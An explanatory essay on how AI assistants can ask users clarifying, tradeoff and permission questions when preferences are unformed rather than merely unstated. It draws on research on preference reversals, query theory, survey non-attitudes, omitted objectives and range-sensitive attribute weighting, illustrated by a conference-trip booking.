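# Asking questions people can answer when their preferences are not yet formed

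## Preferences that are unstated and preferences that are unformed

Preference elicitation means learning what someone wants by asking questions, offering choices, collecting ratings or watching how the person reacts to examples. Economists use it to estimate what people would pay for clean water or protected wetlands. Doctors face it whenever a patient has to choose between treatments, and the builders of AI assistants now face it too. An AI assistant here means a program that carries out requests made in ordinary language. It can search, write, book, buy and send messages for its user.

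Few requests cover everything the job requires. The assistant can fill a gap by guessing, asking the user, or showing something, such as a draft or shortlist, and going by the reaction. Guessing can lead to a wrong purchase. Asking avoids this risk only if the user has an answer, and often the user has never considered the question.

Suppose an academic asks an assistant to book a trip to a conference but gives no other details. The user knows the dates and forgot to mention them. The cheap flight has a long layover and the direct one costs more, so the choice depends on how much the user would pay to save an hour of travel, which they have never thought about. If the airline cancels the flight overnight, the assistant could buy a seat on another one at once or wake the user first. The user cannot say in advance which it should do, because the answer would depend on the circumstances.

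### Preferences, and questions about them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". To help a user choose a flight, the assistant needs to know whether they prefer the $400 flight with a layover to the $650 direct flight. Knowing that they want a cheap, short flight does not help much, because nearly everyone does.

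Economic theory usually assumes that people have an answer to every comparison of this kind. The psychologist Paul Slovic states this assumption in *The Construction of Preference* (1995): a person's preferences are complete if, for all options x and y, the person prefers x to y, prefers y to x, or is indifferent between them. Indifference counts as an answer, though it is easy to confuse with having no answer. Someone who is indifferent between two flights will take whichever one drops in price by ten dollars, but someone who has not worked out how to compare them will probably still be undecided after the discount.

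Elicitation is any procedure for learning what someone wants, and an assistant can do much of it with three kinds of question. A clarifying question, asked before or during the work, is about the user's request: "Which dates?" A tradeoff question is about how much of one thing the user would give up for another: "How much more would you pay to arrive three hours earlier?" A permission question is about what the assistant may do, such as spend, send, delete or read private data: "If the airline cancels, may I rebook without asking you?"

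Permission questions need their own category because a request does not settle them. A user who wants a trip booked probably has the dates somewhere in their email, but that does not mean the assistant may read the whole mailbox to find them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for. The practitioners also cared about whether they could undo an action and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened, concerns that have little to do with which flight is best.

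An assistant also cannot simply ask about every action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and examines five commercial agents, lists low user effort among the field's main concerns. As an alternative to constant permission requests, the commercial agents tended to offer only automated guardrails that users cannot always control.

### A missing answer and a missing preference

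The user wants to travel on the dates of the conference but has not told the assistant, so this is an *unstated preference*. The assistant can learn it by asking a single clarifying question. How much the user values an hour of travel is an *unformed preference*. The user has no settled view yet, and they cannot answer a direct question about it until they have formed one, alone or with help.

Much work on AI assistants deals only with unstated preferences. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) compare the assistant's job to 20 Questions, with a hidden preference in place of the hidden object. In their tests, one language model plays a user with fixed preferences who answers truthfully, the model under test asks one question per turn, and a third model judges whether the final response satisfies all the user's preferences. In one case, the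 user asks for restaurants in Mumbai without mentioning that they avoid spicy food. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, first asked about regions of India, particular dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question.

Retrieving an unstated preference takes some skill. Success rates across the benchmark ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden items. It is still a search problem, though, because the preference already exists and asking better questions uncovers it sooner.

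Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, describe a case where searching does not help. A user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, gets one in a neutral, formal tone, feels that it is wrong and suggests that a "unique tone" might be better. The assistant asks what type, but the user is not sure. The next draft is too emotional, and the one after that is too distant. The user realises only several turns later that the essay should be emotionally restrained but still personally revealing. The user had not yet formed this preference when the assistant asked, so there was, in the paper's words, "nothing to surface".

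In their formal version, I_t is the set of requirements the user has formed by turn t, and R(I_t) is the set of refinements the user has not formed but could adopt if the conversation brought them up. The user can only voice what is in I_t. An unstated preference is therefore one that is in I_t but left out of the message, while an unformed preference is outside I_t. A person who knows only that a poem should feature a pet has "a pet" in I_t and "a cat" in R(I_t). Asking this person "what type of pet?" won't help, because they don't have an answer yet. A draft with a cat in it, or a question that mentions cats, might move "a cat" into I_t.

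Users may also lack a preference because they have never heard of the thing in question. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a first-time hiker who shops for boots without knowing that tread depth affects which terrain is safe.

The word "unformed" can cover two different cases. Kim and colleagues assume in their model that the user already leans towards some answer and will recognise it on seeing it, which they call discovery. They concede that in practice a user may begin with no direction and construct what they want entirely through the interaction, which gives the assistant more influence over the result. A *constructed preference* is one that a person puts together while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Discovery and construction may be very hard to tell apart from outside, since in both cases the user first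 has no answer and then has one.

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) argue in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they must build specific preferences out of more basic values, looking for cues in a world that may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative. The academic has plenty of basic values that bear on the flight, such as, perhaps, a dislike of arriving exhausted and some guilt about spending the department's money, but these values do not include a number of dollars per hour.

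It is not so strange that the user has no dollar figure for an hour of travel. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, arrange goods along a continuum by how much experience people have of buying them. Groceries are at one end, where people can fairly easily express the strength of a preference as a price. Appliances, cars and homes are further along, and wilderness and endangered species are at the far end, where people may value something strongly without having a dollar figure for it. An hour of travel seems to fall somewhere in the middle. The user has bought plenty of flights, but always as bundles of price, time, airline and airport, because nobody sells the hour separately.

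Our academic's preference about rebooking is unformed in a different way. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study in which people wrote standing rules for an agent, concludes that people may know they want to decide case by case yet be unwilling or unable to turn that into a broad rule. The academic might be happy with a free seat on a flight two hours later but furious about an expensive seat on a flight that lands after the conference dinner. "Ask me when it happens" is a well-formed preference about who decides, but they have no preference yet about what to decide, and perhaps cannot form one until a flight has been cancelled and they know the alternatives.

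Other permission preferences are formed but unstated. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that people often reveal what an agent may do in how they word their instructions, and that an individual's permission preferences are highly consistent within a context. So an assistant can't tell whether a user already has a preference just from the fact that a question is about permissions.

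### Why the assistant sees the same gap

The user's request to book the trip doesn't include dates, how much an hour is worth to them, or a rule about rebooking. The assistant can't tell from the wording that the user forgot to give the dates but has never settled the other two.

A reply sometimes shows that a preference is unformed, as when the user in the essay example says "not sure". But a fluent reply is weak evidence that the preference existed before the question. In the Mumbai example, the simulated user's profile lists only one preference, avoiding spicy food. Yet when GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, the simulated user replied that it especially liked Indian, Italian and Chinese food. It had apparently made this up on the spot, and it sounded just as confident as when it later gave the one answer that did come from its profile. The simulated user was a language model, so the example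 doesn't show whether people do the same, but psychologists have run many experiments on that question.

An assistant can mistake an unstated preference for an unformed one, or the reverse, and the second mistake can do more harm. If it treats travel dates as unformed, it might send three sample itineraries to someone who could have typed the dates in five seconds, which is annoying but harmless. If it treats the value of an hour as unstated, it will ask for a figure and probably get one. The user types "$30", mostly to get past the question. The assistant stores the number and, months later, books a seven-hour layover to save $220, because that saving works out to more than $30 an hour.

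### Three umpires

How much a question designer should worry about this depends on what they think a question does. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler set out the options in 1990 with a joke about three baseball umpires, who rule on whether a pitch is a ball or a strike. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic reprints the joke at the start of the review already mentioned.

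The umpire who calls them as he sees them represents the view that values exist in the way body temperature does, and that people perceive and report them as best they can, possibly with bias. On this view, a question is an imperfect measuring instrument, so its designer should take several readings, vary the method, and look for bias and correct it. The assistant might ask the academic for a price per hour, then offer a choice between two real flights, and treat any disagreement between the answers as error around a true figure.

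The umpire who calls them as they are represents the view that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. If so, one question is enough to learn a preference, and its wording hardly matters as long as the user understands it. The designer only has to choose an efficient set and order of questions. The 20 Questions picture fits this view, and so does the user Saracay and colleagues call an expert, who can answer any question about any feature. They object that this assumption rewards bad behaviour in assistants, because if every question gets a perfect answer, the best strategy is to bombard the user with questions at the start.

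The last umpire's view is that people commonly construct their values as they answer. Tversky and Thaler thought this view best fitted the research they reviewed. It is much less comfortable for the designer, because the form of the question becomes one of the causes of the answer. *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, describes elicitation as a neutral tool when people have well-defined opinions. When they have none, according to the chapter, elicitation can confuse them, which adds random error. It can hint at a correct response, which adds systematic error. It can also suggest that their opinions are clearer than they are, which makes the answers too extreme. A form that asks the academic for the value of an hour, with $50 already filled in, both hints at a correct response and suggests that the academic's opinion is clearer than it is.

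Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers of such surveys should work as architects, who build a defensible expression of value, and "not as archaeologists", who dig one up. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) extend the metaphor by calling for a "building code", a set of guidelines against typical faults in construction. They add that the code has to depend on whether the purpose is to predict a choice or to design a good one. In the conference trip example, an assistant meant to predict what the academic would have booked alone should reproduce the academic's habits, including the hasty ones. If the aim is a booking that the academic will still endorse after the journey, the assistant should probably bring up the layover, the early start and the cost before asking for any figure.

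The three views differ most clearly in how they explain why two equivalent questions get different answers. Theories of rational choice rule this out under the principle of invariance, which holds that a preference should not depend on how the options are described or how the preference is elicited. If people know their values the way they know the multiplication table, a discrepancy can only mean that somebody misunderstood the question. If values exist but have to be measured, like body temperature, at least one of the answers was off, and there is still a right value to look for. If people form the value only when asked, there may be no earlier value that either answer got wrong. A discrepancy alone doesn't show which of the last two views is right, since a biased measurement of an existing value would also produce one.

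No single umpire is right about every preference. Slovic applies the constructive view to options that are "important, complex, and perhaps unfamiliar", giving jobs, homes and surgical treatments as examples. In a 2010 review, Van Boven and colleagues cite calls for a better understanding of when people construct their preferences and when they do not. Each of the three umpires seems to be right about some part of a single conference trip. The academic knows the dates, has a real but blurry sense of how unpleasant a five o'clock start would be, and has no price for an hour until someone asks. A consultant who flies every week may have settled on a price years ago and could answer the same tradeoff question by reporting it.

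## How people answer when they have no preference ready

If people form some preferences while answering, they could sincerely give different answers when asked about the same preference in two ways. Psychologists have tested this mostly with gambles, because a gamble has only a few parts and the experimenter can state them all.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets like this one:

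- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students, who never played any of the bets, first picked the one they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

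Someone who would rather play a safe bet than a long shot should also ask a higher price for the safe bet. Across six pairs of such bets, the students chose the safe bet about half the time, yet they put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. For every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the 173 students later priced the long shot higher.

This is a *preference reversal*. It violates *procedure invariance*, the part of the invariance principle that says equivalent methods of asking should rank the options in the same order. Slovic compares this to weighing. Whether we put two objects on a pan balance or weigh each one separately on a scale, the same object comes out heavier. Choosing is like using the balance and pricing is like using the scale, but choosing and pricing often rank the same options differently.

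Carelessness does not explain the result very well. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which each student has one true ranking and slips at random in both tasks. They reckoned that such slips would have produced reversals in both directions about equally often. But the students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. They also felt just as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the ones they stuck to. So a designer can't simply treat answers as noisy readings of a true value and average out the noise.

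In a stricter test in the same paper, 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. Each student made every choice and set every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final round. Six students still reversed at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. One student, whose interview transcript Lichtenstein and Slovic released, chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but he priced the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550.

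Anyone who answers like this can lose points without playing a bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buys the safe bet back for 400. He has lost 150 points and owns neither bet, and the experimenter can start again. The experimenters interviewed the 11 students who had reversed their preferences and pressed them to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this "money pump". The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected how they really felt.

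### Why the answers differ

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people who price an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and work downwards. For the safe bet, they start at $4 and need to adjust very little because the win is nearly certain. For the long shot, they start at $16 and should come down a long way, but they stop too early. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare odds with odds and losses with losses.

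Another of their experiments, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. More people priced the long shot higher when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize was almost unrelated to how many people chose it (−0.03). Potential losses affected choices but not prices. Some students had noticed the difference. One said that in a choice he had picked the bet "more sure to produce some points", and that his view of the long shot changed when he had nothing to compare it with.

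Slovic also describes a later experiment, which he ran with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, that shows where the inconsistency comes from. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet but prices it at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. The experimenters have this person choose between each bet and a sum in the middle, say $4. If the person takes the $4 over the long shot, then their $5 price was too high, judged by their own choices. Around 90% of the reversals came from mismatches between prices and choices, and only 10% from circular choices. Nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone. Slovic warns that "overpricing" is only a label for the mismatch and doesn't imply that the choice is the true preference and the price is the mistake.

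Preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other, seem to be caused partly by the unit of the answer. If the answer has to be in dollars, people give extra weight to the parts of the option that are already in dollars. When Slovic and his colleagues replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambling. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

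### Attempts to make reversals go away

Lichtenstein and Slovic's follow-up study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, took the experiment to a Las Vegas casino, where the players had come by choice and had some experience of betting. For one pair of bets, 87% of the players who chose the safe bet then asked a higher price for the long shot. Players also reversed their preferences with bets that lose money on average.

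Economists had good reason to want a different result, since a consumer without a consistent ranking is hard to fit into their theories. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments openly designed to discredit the finding as applied to economics. They listed 13 possible objections, including that people behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists. They used special incentives, let participants say they were indifferent, and had economists run the study, but the reversals persisted. Slovic's review covers several further attempts. In one, an economist put the cash on a desk in front of the participants and increased the possible losses, which made reversals somewhat less frequent, though many remained. The reversals disappeared only in later market experiments that repeated the task and penalized inconsistent choices.

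### Working an answer out from basic values

To answer a question about a preference, people have to understand it, recall relevant information, weigh what they recall, and express the result in the form the question requires. People with a settled preference can skip most of these steps, but those without one have to do them all, often within a few seconds, and can make a mistake at any step. The gambling experiments mainly show what happens near the end of the process, when people have to turn a mix of odds and payoffs into a price.

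Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein call the values people express when they have no preference ready *labile*, meaning that they shift easily. *Knowing What You Want* warns that elicitation can distort people's answers. Someone who relies on such an answer may act when caution would be better, or overlook that a poorly formulated view still needs work.

If people infer specific preferences from basic values, as Fischhoff and colleagues argue, their answers can be labile even when their values are stable, because the inference can come out differently each time. When asked about price, the academic thinks of the department's money and picks the layover. When asked about the day of the talk, the academic thinks about being tired and picks the direct flight. Fischhoff and colleagues sort the possible influences on this inference into the person, the thing they are judging, the form of the response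 and the surrounding context. They think people have a better chance of learning what they want if they understand these influences.

### The order in which considerations come to mind

If an answer depends on what a person recalls, it matters how recall works. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, argue that preferences behave like other things people remember. People neither build them from scratch each time nor read them off a fixed list. Their explanation, known as query theory, is roughly this:

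1. Faced with a decision, a person silently asks themselves a series of smaller questions, such as what is good about an option and what is bad about it.
2. They take these questions one at a time, usually without noticing.
3. The earlier questions bring up more material, because recalling one set of thoughts makes competing thoughts temporarily harder to reach.
4. The answer reflects the balance of whatever came to mind.

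Weber and Johnson use a telephone number to illustrate the interference. You have just moved house and have almost recalled your new number when somebody reads out the old one, and you can no longer remember the new one.

Columbia Business School's *Query theory and aspect listing* gives the example of choosing between a $40 gift card today and a $45 one in a week. If you first think of a book you want to read now, you are likely to take the $40. If you first think that you don't need anything right now, waiting looks better. The task often determines what people think of first. According to Weber and Johnson, people who have to pick an option look for its good points first, while people who have to reject one start with the bad points.

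Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan tested the theory in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007) as an explanation of the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had shown this effect in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect* by giving mugs to a random half of their participants and opening a market. Because the mugs were assigned by chance, about half should have changed hands, but far fewer did.

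Johnson and his colleagues asked people who owned a mug, and people who did not, to list their thoughts while deciding what it was worth. They then scored the order of the thoughts. If n is the number of thoughts, and M₊ and M₋ are the median positions in the list of the thoughts that raise the mug's value and those that lower it, the score is

2(M₋ − M₊) / n

If someone lists two good points and then two bad ones, the median positions are 1.5 for the good points and 3.5 for the bad, so the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 1. Someone who lists the bad points first scores −1. Owners averaged 0.62 and non-owners 0.26. Both averages are positive, so non-owners also tended to begin with the mug's good points, though less strongly than owners.

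That difference could arise because people settle on a price and then list thoughts that justify it, so the researchers also told people which kind of thought to list first. When owners had to begin with the bad points and non-owners with the good ones, the gap between their prices shrank or disappeared.

Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick, whose experiments are discussed on the research blog Data Colada, argue for a rival explanation: the gap appears when people think the market price differs from what the object is worth to them. On this account, there should be no gap if someone values a mug at $2 and believes it sells for $2, and the experiments repeatedly found none. This is a good reason not to treat every gap between buyers and sellers as a sign of constructed preferences. But their explanation seems less able to account for the reordering result, since listing the bad points first shouldn't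 change what anyone thinks mugs sell for.

Context can also bring a consideration to mind when no question mentions it. Weber and Johnson describe an online shop that showed some visitors a background of blue sky and clouds, which had made people think of comfort in earlier tests. These visitors were more likely than others to choose a comfortable, expensive couch over a cheaper, less comfortable one. Wording and defaults probably work partly in the same way.

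### Opinions people give because someone asked

Survey researchers found a similar problem in politics. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews with the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some policy questions, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers would have matched less well after four years than after two, but they matched about equally well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on these questions and that most of the others were answering more or less at random. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

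Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that the same instability came largely from vague questions, and that the answers were imperfect measurements of much steadier opinions. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that most people have several conflicting considerations on an issue and answer from whichever are on their minds at the time. Their account is close to query theory and seems more plausible to me than pure randomness, since people who waver between two real considerations would also give inconsistent answers from one interview to the next.

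People will even give an opinion on something that does not exist. When George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans in the late 1970s about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", about a third took a position on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. With real issues, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that offering an explicit "no opinion" option often drew about a fifth of respondents away from substantive answers.

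Jon Krosnick and colleagues found in 2002 that offering a "don't know" option did not make the remaining answers more reliable. The option attracted people who were making little effort, especially late in a questionnaire, which suggests that some of them had a view but avoided working it out. An assistant that offers the academic a "no preference" button would face the same problem. Some users will press it because they don't know what an hour of travel is worth to them, and others because they want to get back to work.

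Some people know that they have no definite answer. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* that such people may deliberately choose differently on different occasions for that reason. They could say so to an assistant if it gave them the chance.

### What people forget to mention

Even people who care about a decision and know the subject leave out much of what matters to them when they list their objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective relevant to an important decision of their own. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30 and matched these to their own list. Ticked objectives without a match were ones they had recognised but failed to list.

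| Decision | People | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Only recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing a business school, with importance ranked a week later | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, people missed slightly more than half of their own objectives. Students choosing an internship did no better than the other participants, even though they were already interviewing for one and had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult others.

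The objectives people left out were often important to them. In the study with the week's delay, 35% of the students had failed to list the objective they later ranked as most important, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. On a nine-point importance scale, the internship students rated the objectives they had listed at 7.4 and the ones they had only recognised at 6.8.

The students were probably not just ticking anything on the list that sounded respectable. To check for this, Bond and colleagues added two extra items to the internship ratings. "Allows me to mentor other employees", which nobody had mentioned, was rated 2.9. "Helps me improve my communication skills", a reasonable objective that only five students had ticked, was rated 4.7. The objectives students recognised from the list scored well above both. The matching may even have made the students' own lists look more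 complete than they were, because some students counted very loose matches. One matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to an item about networking contacts.

A case from business suggests the same thing. Keeney interviewed 12 executives of a new software company for about an hour each and combined their answers into 39 objectives. Each executive had named 14 of them on average. The group agreed that the full list expressed what the company wanted, but agreeing to a list in a meeting is weaker evidence than ticking items one by one.

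These experiments can't separate unstated preferences from unformed ones. A student who overlooks "is near family or friends" and then ranks it among their top objectives has probably cared about it all along, so the preference is unstated, but an open question can't elicit it. Students may have formed some of the other preferences they ticked when they read the list. Either way, the academic who is asked "What matters to you for this trip?" is likely to mention about half of what matters. Bond and colleagues did not test whether the omissions lead to worse decisions.

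A later paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), traces the omissions to two causes. People don't consider a broad enough range of objectives, and they don't think deeply enough within the range they do consider. Naming categories of objectives helped, and so did warning people that they had missed something important and telling them to try harder. Sample objectives helped less. An assistant could therefore ask about "cost, comfort, timing and what you need to do on arrival" without suggesting what the academic should want in any of these categories.

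### Constructed or discovered?

Plott disputed the idea that people have no preference before they are asked. He had failed to get rid of preference reversals in 1979, and later proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, which holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they can act on them. In his view, their first answers to an unfamiliar question show confusion or impulse, which fade with experience.

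Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that people have *inherent preferences*, which are dispositions that exist before they encounter an option. For example, someone may pick a medium pillow only because the shop also sells a soft and a firm one, but how well they sleep on it doesn't depend on the other pillows.

There is decent evidence that people discover their preferences. According to Slovic, two sets of market experiments finally eliminated preference reversals through repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman used a milder method, letting people watch the lotteries being played before they answered. People who chose the safe bet now priced it higher on average than the long shot. Reversals became less common, but the usual kind still outnumbered the opposite kind.

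People's answers may also change while their underlying values stay the same. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues had people choose between apartments and also rate how attractive they were. The two methods produced reversals. The researchers could explain these by assuming that people valued the features the same in both tasks but changed their strategy or the weight they gave each feature. Stable values could therefore lie behind the reversals, but the study doesn't establish that they do, because the result depends on choosing the right model.

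I find the market experiments less decisive than they look, because people could learn to avoid a penalty for inconsistency by settling on any ranking and sticking to it. To show discovery, people who start from different answers would have to reach the same one, or at least one that doesn't depend on where they started. The evidence on arbitrary starting points is not encouraging. Weber and Johnson describe an experiment in which students first said whether their selling price for a gamble was above or below a figure taken from their Social Security number. The figure affected the price they then set, although they denied it. Weber and Johnson add that effects of this kind persist despite experience, market feedback and rewards for accuracy. The gap in the mug markets also persisted despite opportunities to learn.

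The two sides disagree less about familiar matters. When Kahneman and colleagues ran their market with tokens instead of mugs, they told each person how much a token was worth to them. As many tokens changed hands as textbooks predict, because the participants had no value to work out. A direct question should work about as well when someone has tried the alternatives many times and quickly learned how each one suited them. The academic has sat in plenty of aisle and window seats and can probably say which is better.

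Having made a decision before does not guarantee that people know their preferences. Business students who had already chosen a school overlooked half their reasons for choosing it. A frequent traveller who always takes the cheap flight learns how a long layover feels, but not whether the extra hours at home or at the conference would have been worth another $250.

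## Questions about tradeoffs

To choose between the academic's flights, an assistant might ask, "How important is price to you?" Most people will have an answer, perhaps "very" or "eight out of ten", but even a sincere answer doesn't help much. Whether someone calls price very important or unimportant, they may pay $20 to save four hours but refuse to pay $2,000.

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value tradeoff as a link between two amounts, such as "$30 for an hour". A person who says only that something is "very important" has given neither amount.

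### Why a weight needs a range

Decision analysts often score options with an *additive value function*:

v(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is an option, such as a flight, and xᵢ is its level on attribute i, such as a price of $400. The function vᵢ turns that level into a score, usually from 0 for the worst level on offer to 1 for the best. The weights wᵢ add up to 1. Each weight represents the value of going from the attribute's worst level to its best, so it depends on how far apart those levels are.

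Suppose the academic would pay $30 to save an hour. In March, flights cost between $400 and $520 and take between six and ten hours. Going from ten hours to six is worth 4 × $30 = $120 to the academic, as much as going from the most expensive flight to the cheapest, so price and time each get a weight of 0.5. In April, the flights take just as long but cost between $400 and $760. The four hours are still worth $120, but the price range is now $360, so price's weight rises to 360/480 = 0.75 and time's falls to 0.25, even though the academic's preference has not changed.

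An assistant that kept the March weights would make a bad booking in April. Suppose it has to choose between a ten-hour flight for $400 and a six-hour flight for $700. With the equal weights from March, the slow flight scores 0.5 and the fast one 0.58, so the assistant spends $300 more to save four hours that the academic values at $120. With the April weights, the slow flight scores higher, 0.75 to 0.375.

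Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, derive the general correction. If the gap between an attribute's worst and best levels becomes T times as valuable, its weight w should become

w′ = Tw / (Tw + 1 − w)

In the example, T is 3 and w is 0.5, which gives 1.5/2 = 0.75. To reuse what it learned on the next trip, an assistant should therefore store the $30, or the ranges along with the weights. Even the $30 is reliable only for similar trips, since the academic may value the tenth hour of a journey more than the third.

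### People rarely adjust for the range

The correction would matter less if people made it themselves when they judged importance. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had 24 psychology students weight six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a natural gas plant. The students then repeated the task after the experimenters had widened or narrowed the range of one attribute, such as the number of break-ins per year. They had explicit instructions to take ranges into account. Of the 40 revised weights from the 20 students who followed the procedure, only 19 moved in the right direction and only one was correct. Because the required changes were small, however, the students' weights gave a different best option from the correct weights in only three of the 40 cases.

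A second experiment used a much simpler problem and a bigger change. Three cars differed in how heavy they were and in fuel economy, which was 10, 20 or 30 miles per gallon. The experimenters said that fuel economy was twice as important as heaviness, which gave it an importance weight of 0.667, and then doubled all the mileage figures. By the formula, the importance weight should rise to 0.8. Of the 34 students who had to say whether it should change, 24 said no and five gave the exact answer. The experimenters told another group that a change was necessary, but this seems mainly to have confused them, since twice as many moved the importance weight the wrong way as the right way.

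The students' answers were easier to defend than the experimenters allowed, because the "correct" answer assumes that every extra mile per gallon is worth the same. Over 100 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. A student thinking about fuel bills could sensibly have lowered the weight.

Later experiments support the same conclusion, though. Von Nitzsch and Weber, in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted their weights too little for changes in attribute ranges with both methods tested. Their index of range sensitivity is 1 if people adjust their weights fully and 0 if they don't adjust them at all. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects results from several studies, including an average index of 0.34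 from von Nitzsch and Weber and the same average from a later team.

How the question is asked makes a large difference. Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). According to Monat's summary, the range sensitivity index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 when they compared the steps from worst to best, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they made explicit tradeoffs between amounts.

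Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspect that people who judge importance already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to drop it when an experimenter changes the list of options. If so, the answer is meaningful, but the assistant doesn't know which range it refers to. Monat asked 42 students and staff at an American university what they would consider a terrible price for an ordinary family car, and their answers ran from $22,000 to $60,000. Two of these people could say that price was "very important" and still disagree widely about what $1,000 was worth.

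Monat's solution is to ask people what range they have in mind and use it. The person names a price that deserves 0 out of 10 and one that deserves 10, and these endpoints stay fixed whatever is for sale. In Monat's test, 67% of participants preferred this to comparing steps from worst to best. It also put the cars in the order Monat expected every time, while the other method led six of the 42 people to rank a cheaper, slightly worse car above one costing $100 more. That is weak evidence of error, since someone might prefer to keep the $100. Monat also designed the test around cars with nearly equal prices, where the other method does worst. Still, fixed endpoints seem useful for an assistant that books many trips for the same person, provided the person has them in mind when judging importance.

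### Putting amounts into the question

*Swing weighting* still uses the range of the available options but makes the person look at it. In April, the assistant could ask the academic to imagine a flight with the worst price and journey time, $760 and ten hours, and then ask whether they would rather cut the price to $400 or the journey to six hours. If they choose the price, the assistant gives that improvement 100 points and asks how many the other deserves. If the academic says 33, the assistant divides each number by the total of 133 and gets weights of about 0.75 for price and 0.25 for journey time.

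British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, recommends this method to officials and warns them not to derive weights from importance alone. In its example, a family choosing a car considers safety important, but should give it a low weight if all the cars on the shortlist are about equally safe, because it then does little to separate them. The guidance also tells officials to check how much the result depends on the weights. In its worked example, raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60% and taking five percentage points from each of two others swaps the top two options.

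Swing weighting fails when people consider the range but adjust their weights too little for it. Monat gives the example of a buyer who starts by giving price a weight of 0.7 when choosing among three cars priced within $200 of each other. Even if the buyer's adjustment reaches 0.62 on the index, as in Fischer's experiment, the cheapest car still wins by 5.07 points to 4.94, although the runner-up is better in every other respect. Full adjustment would reverse the result. People must also assign points on a scale that nobody uses in ordinary life, and the worst flight they are asked to imagine may be one that no airline would sell.

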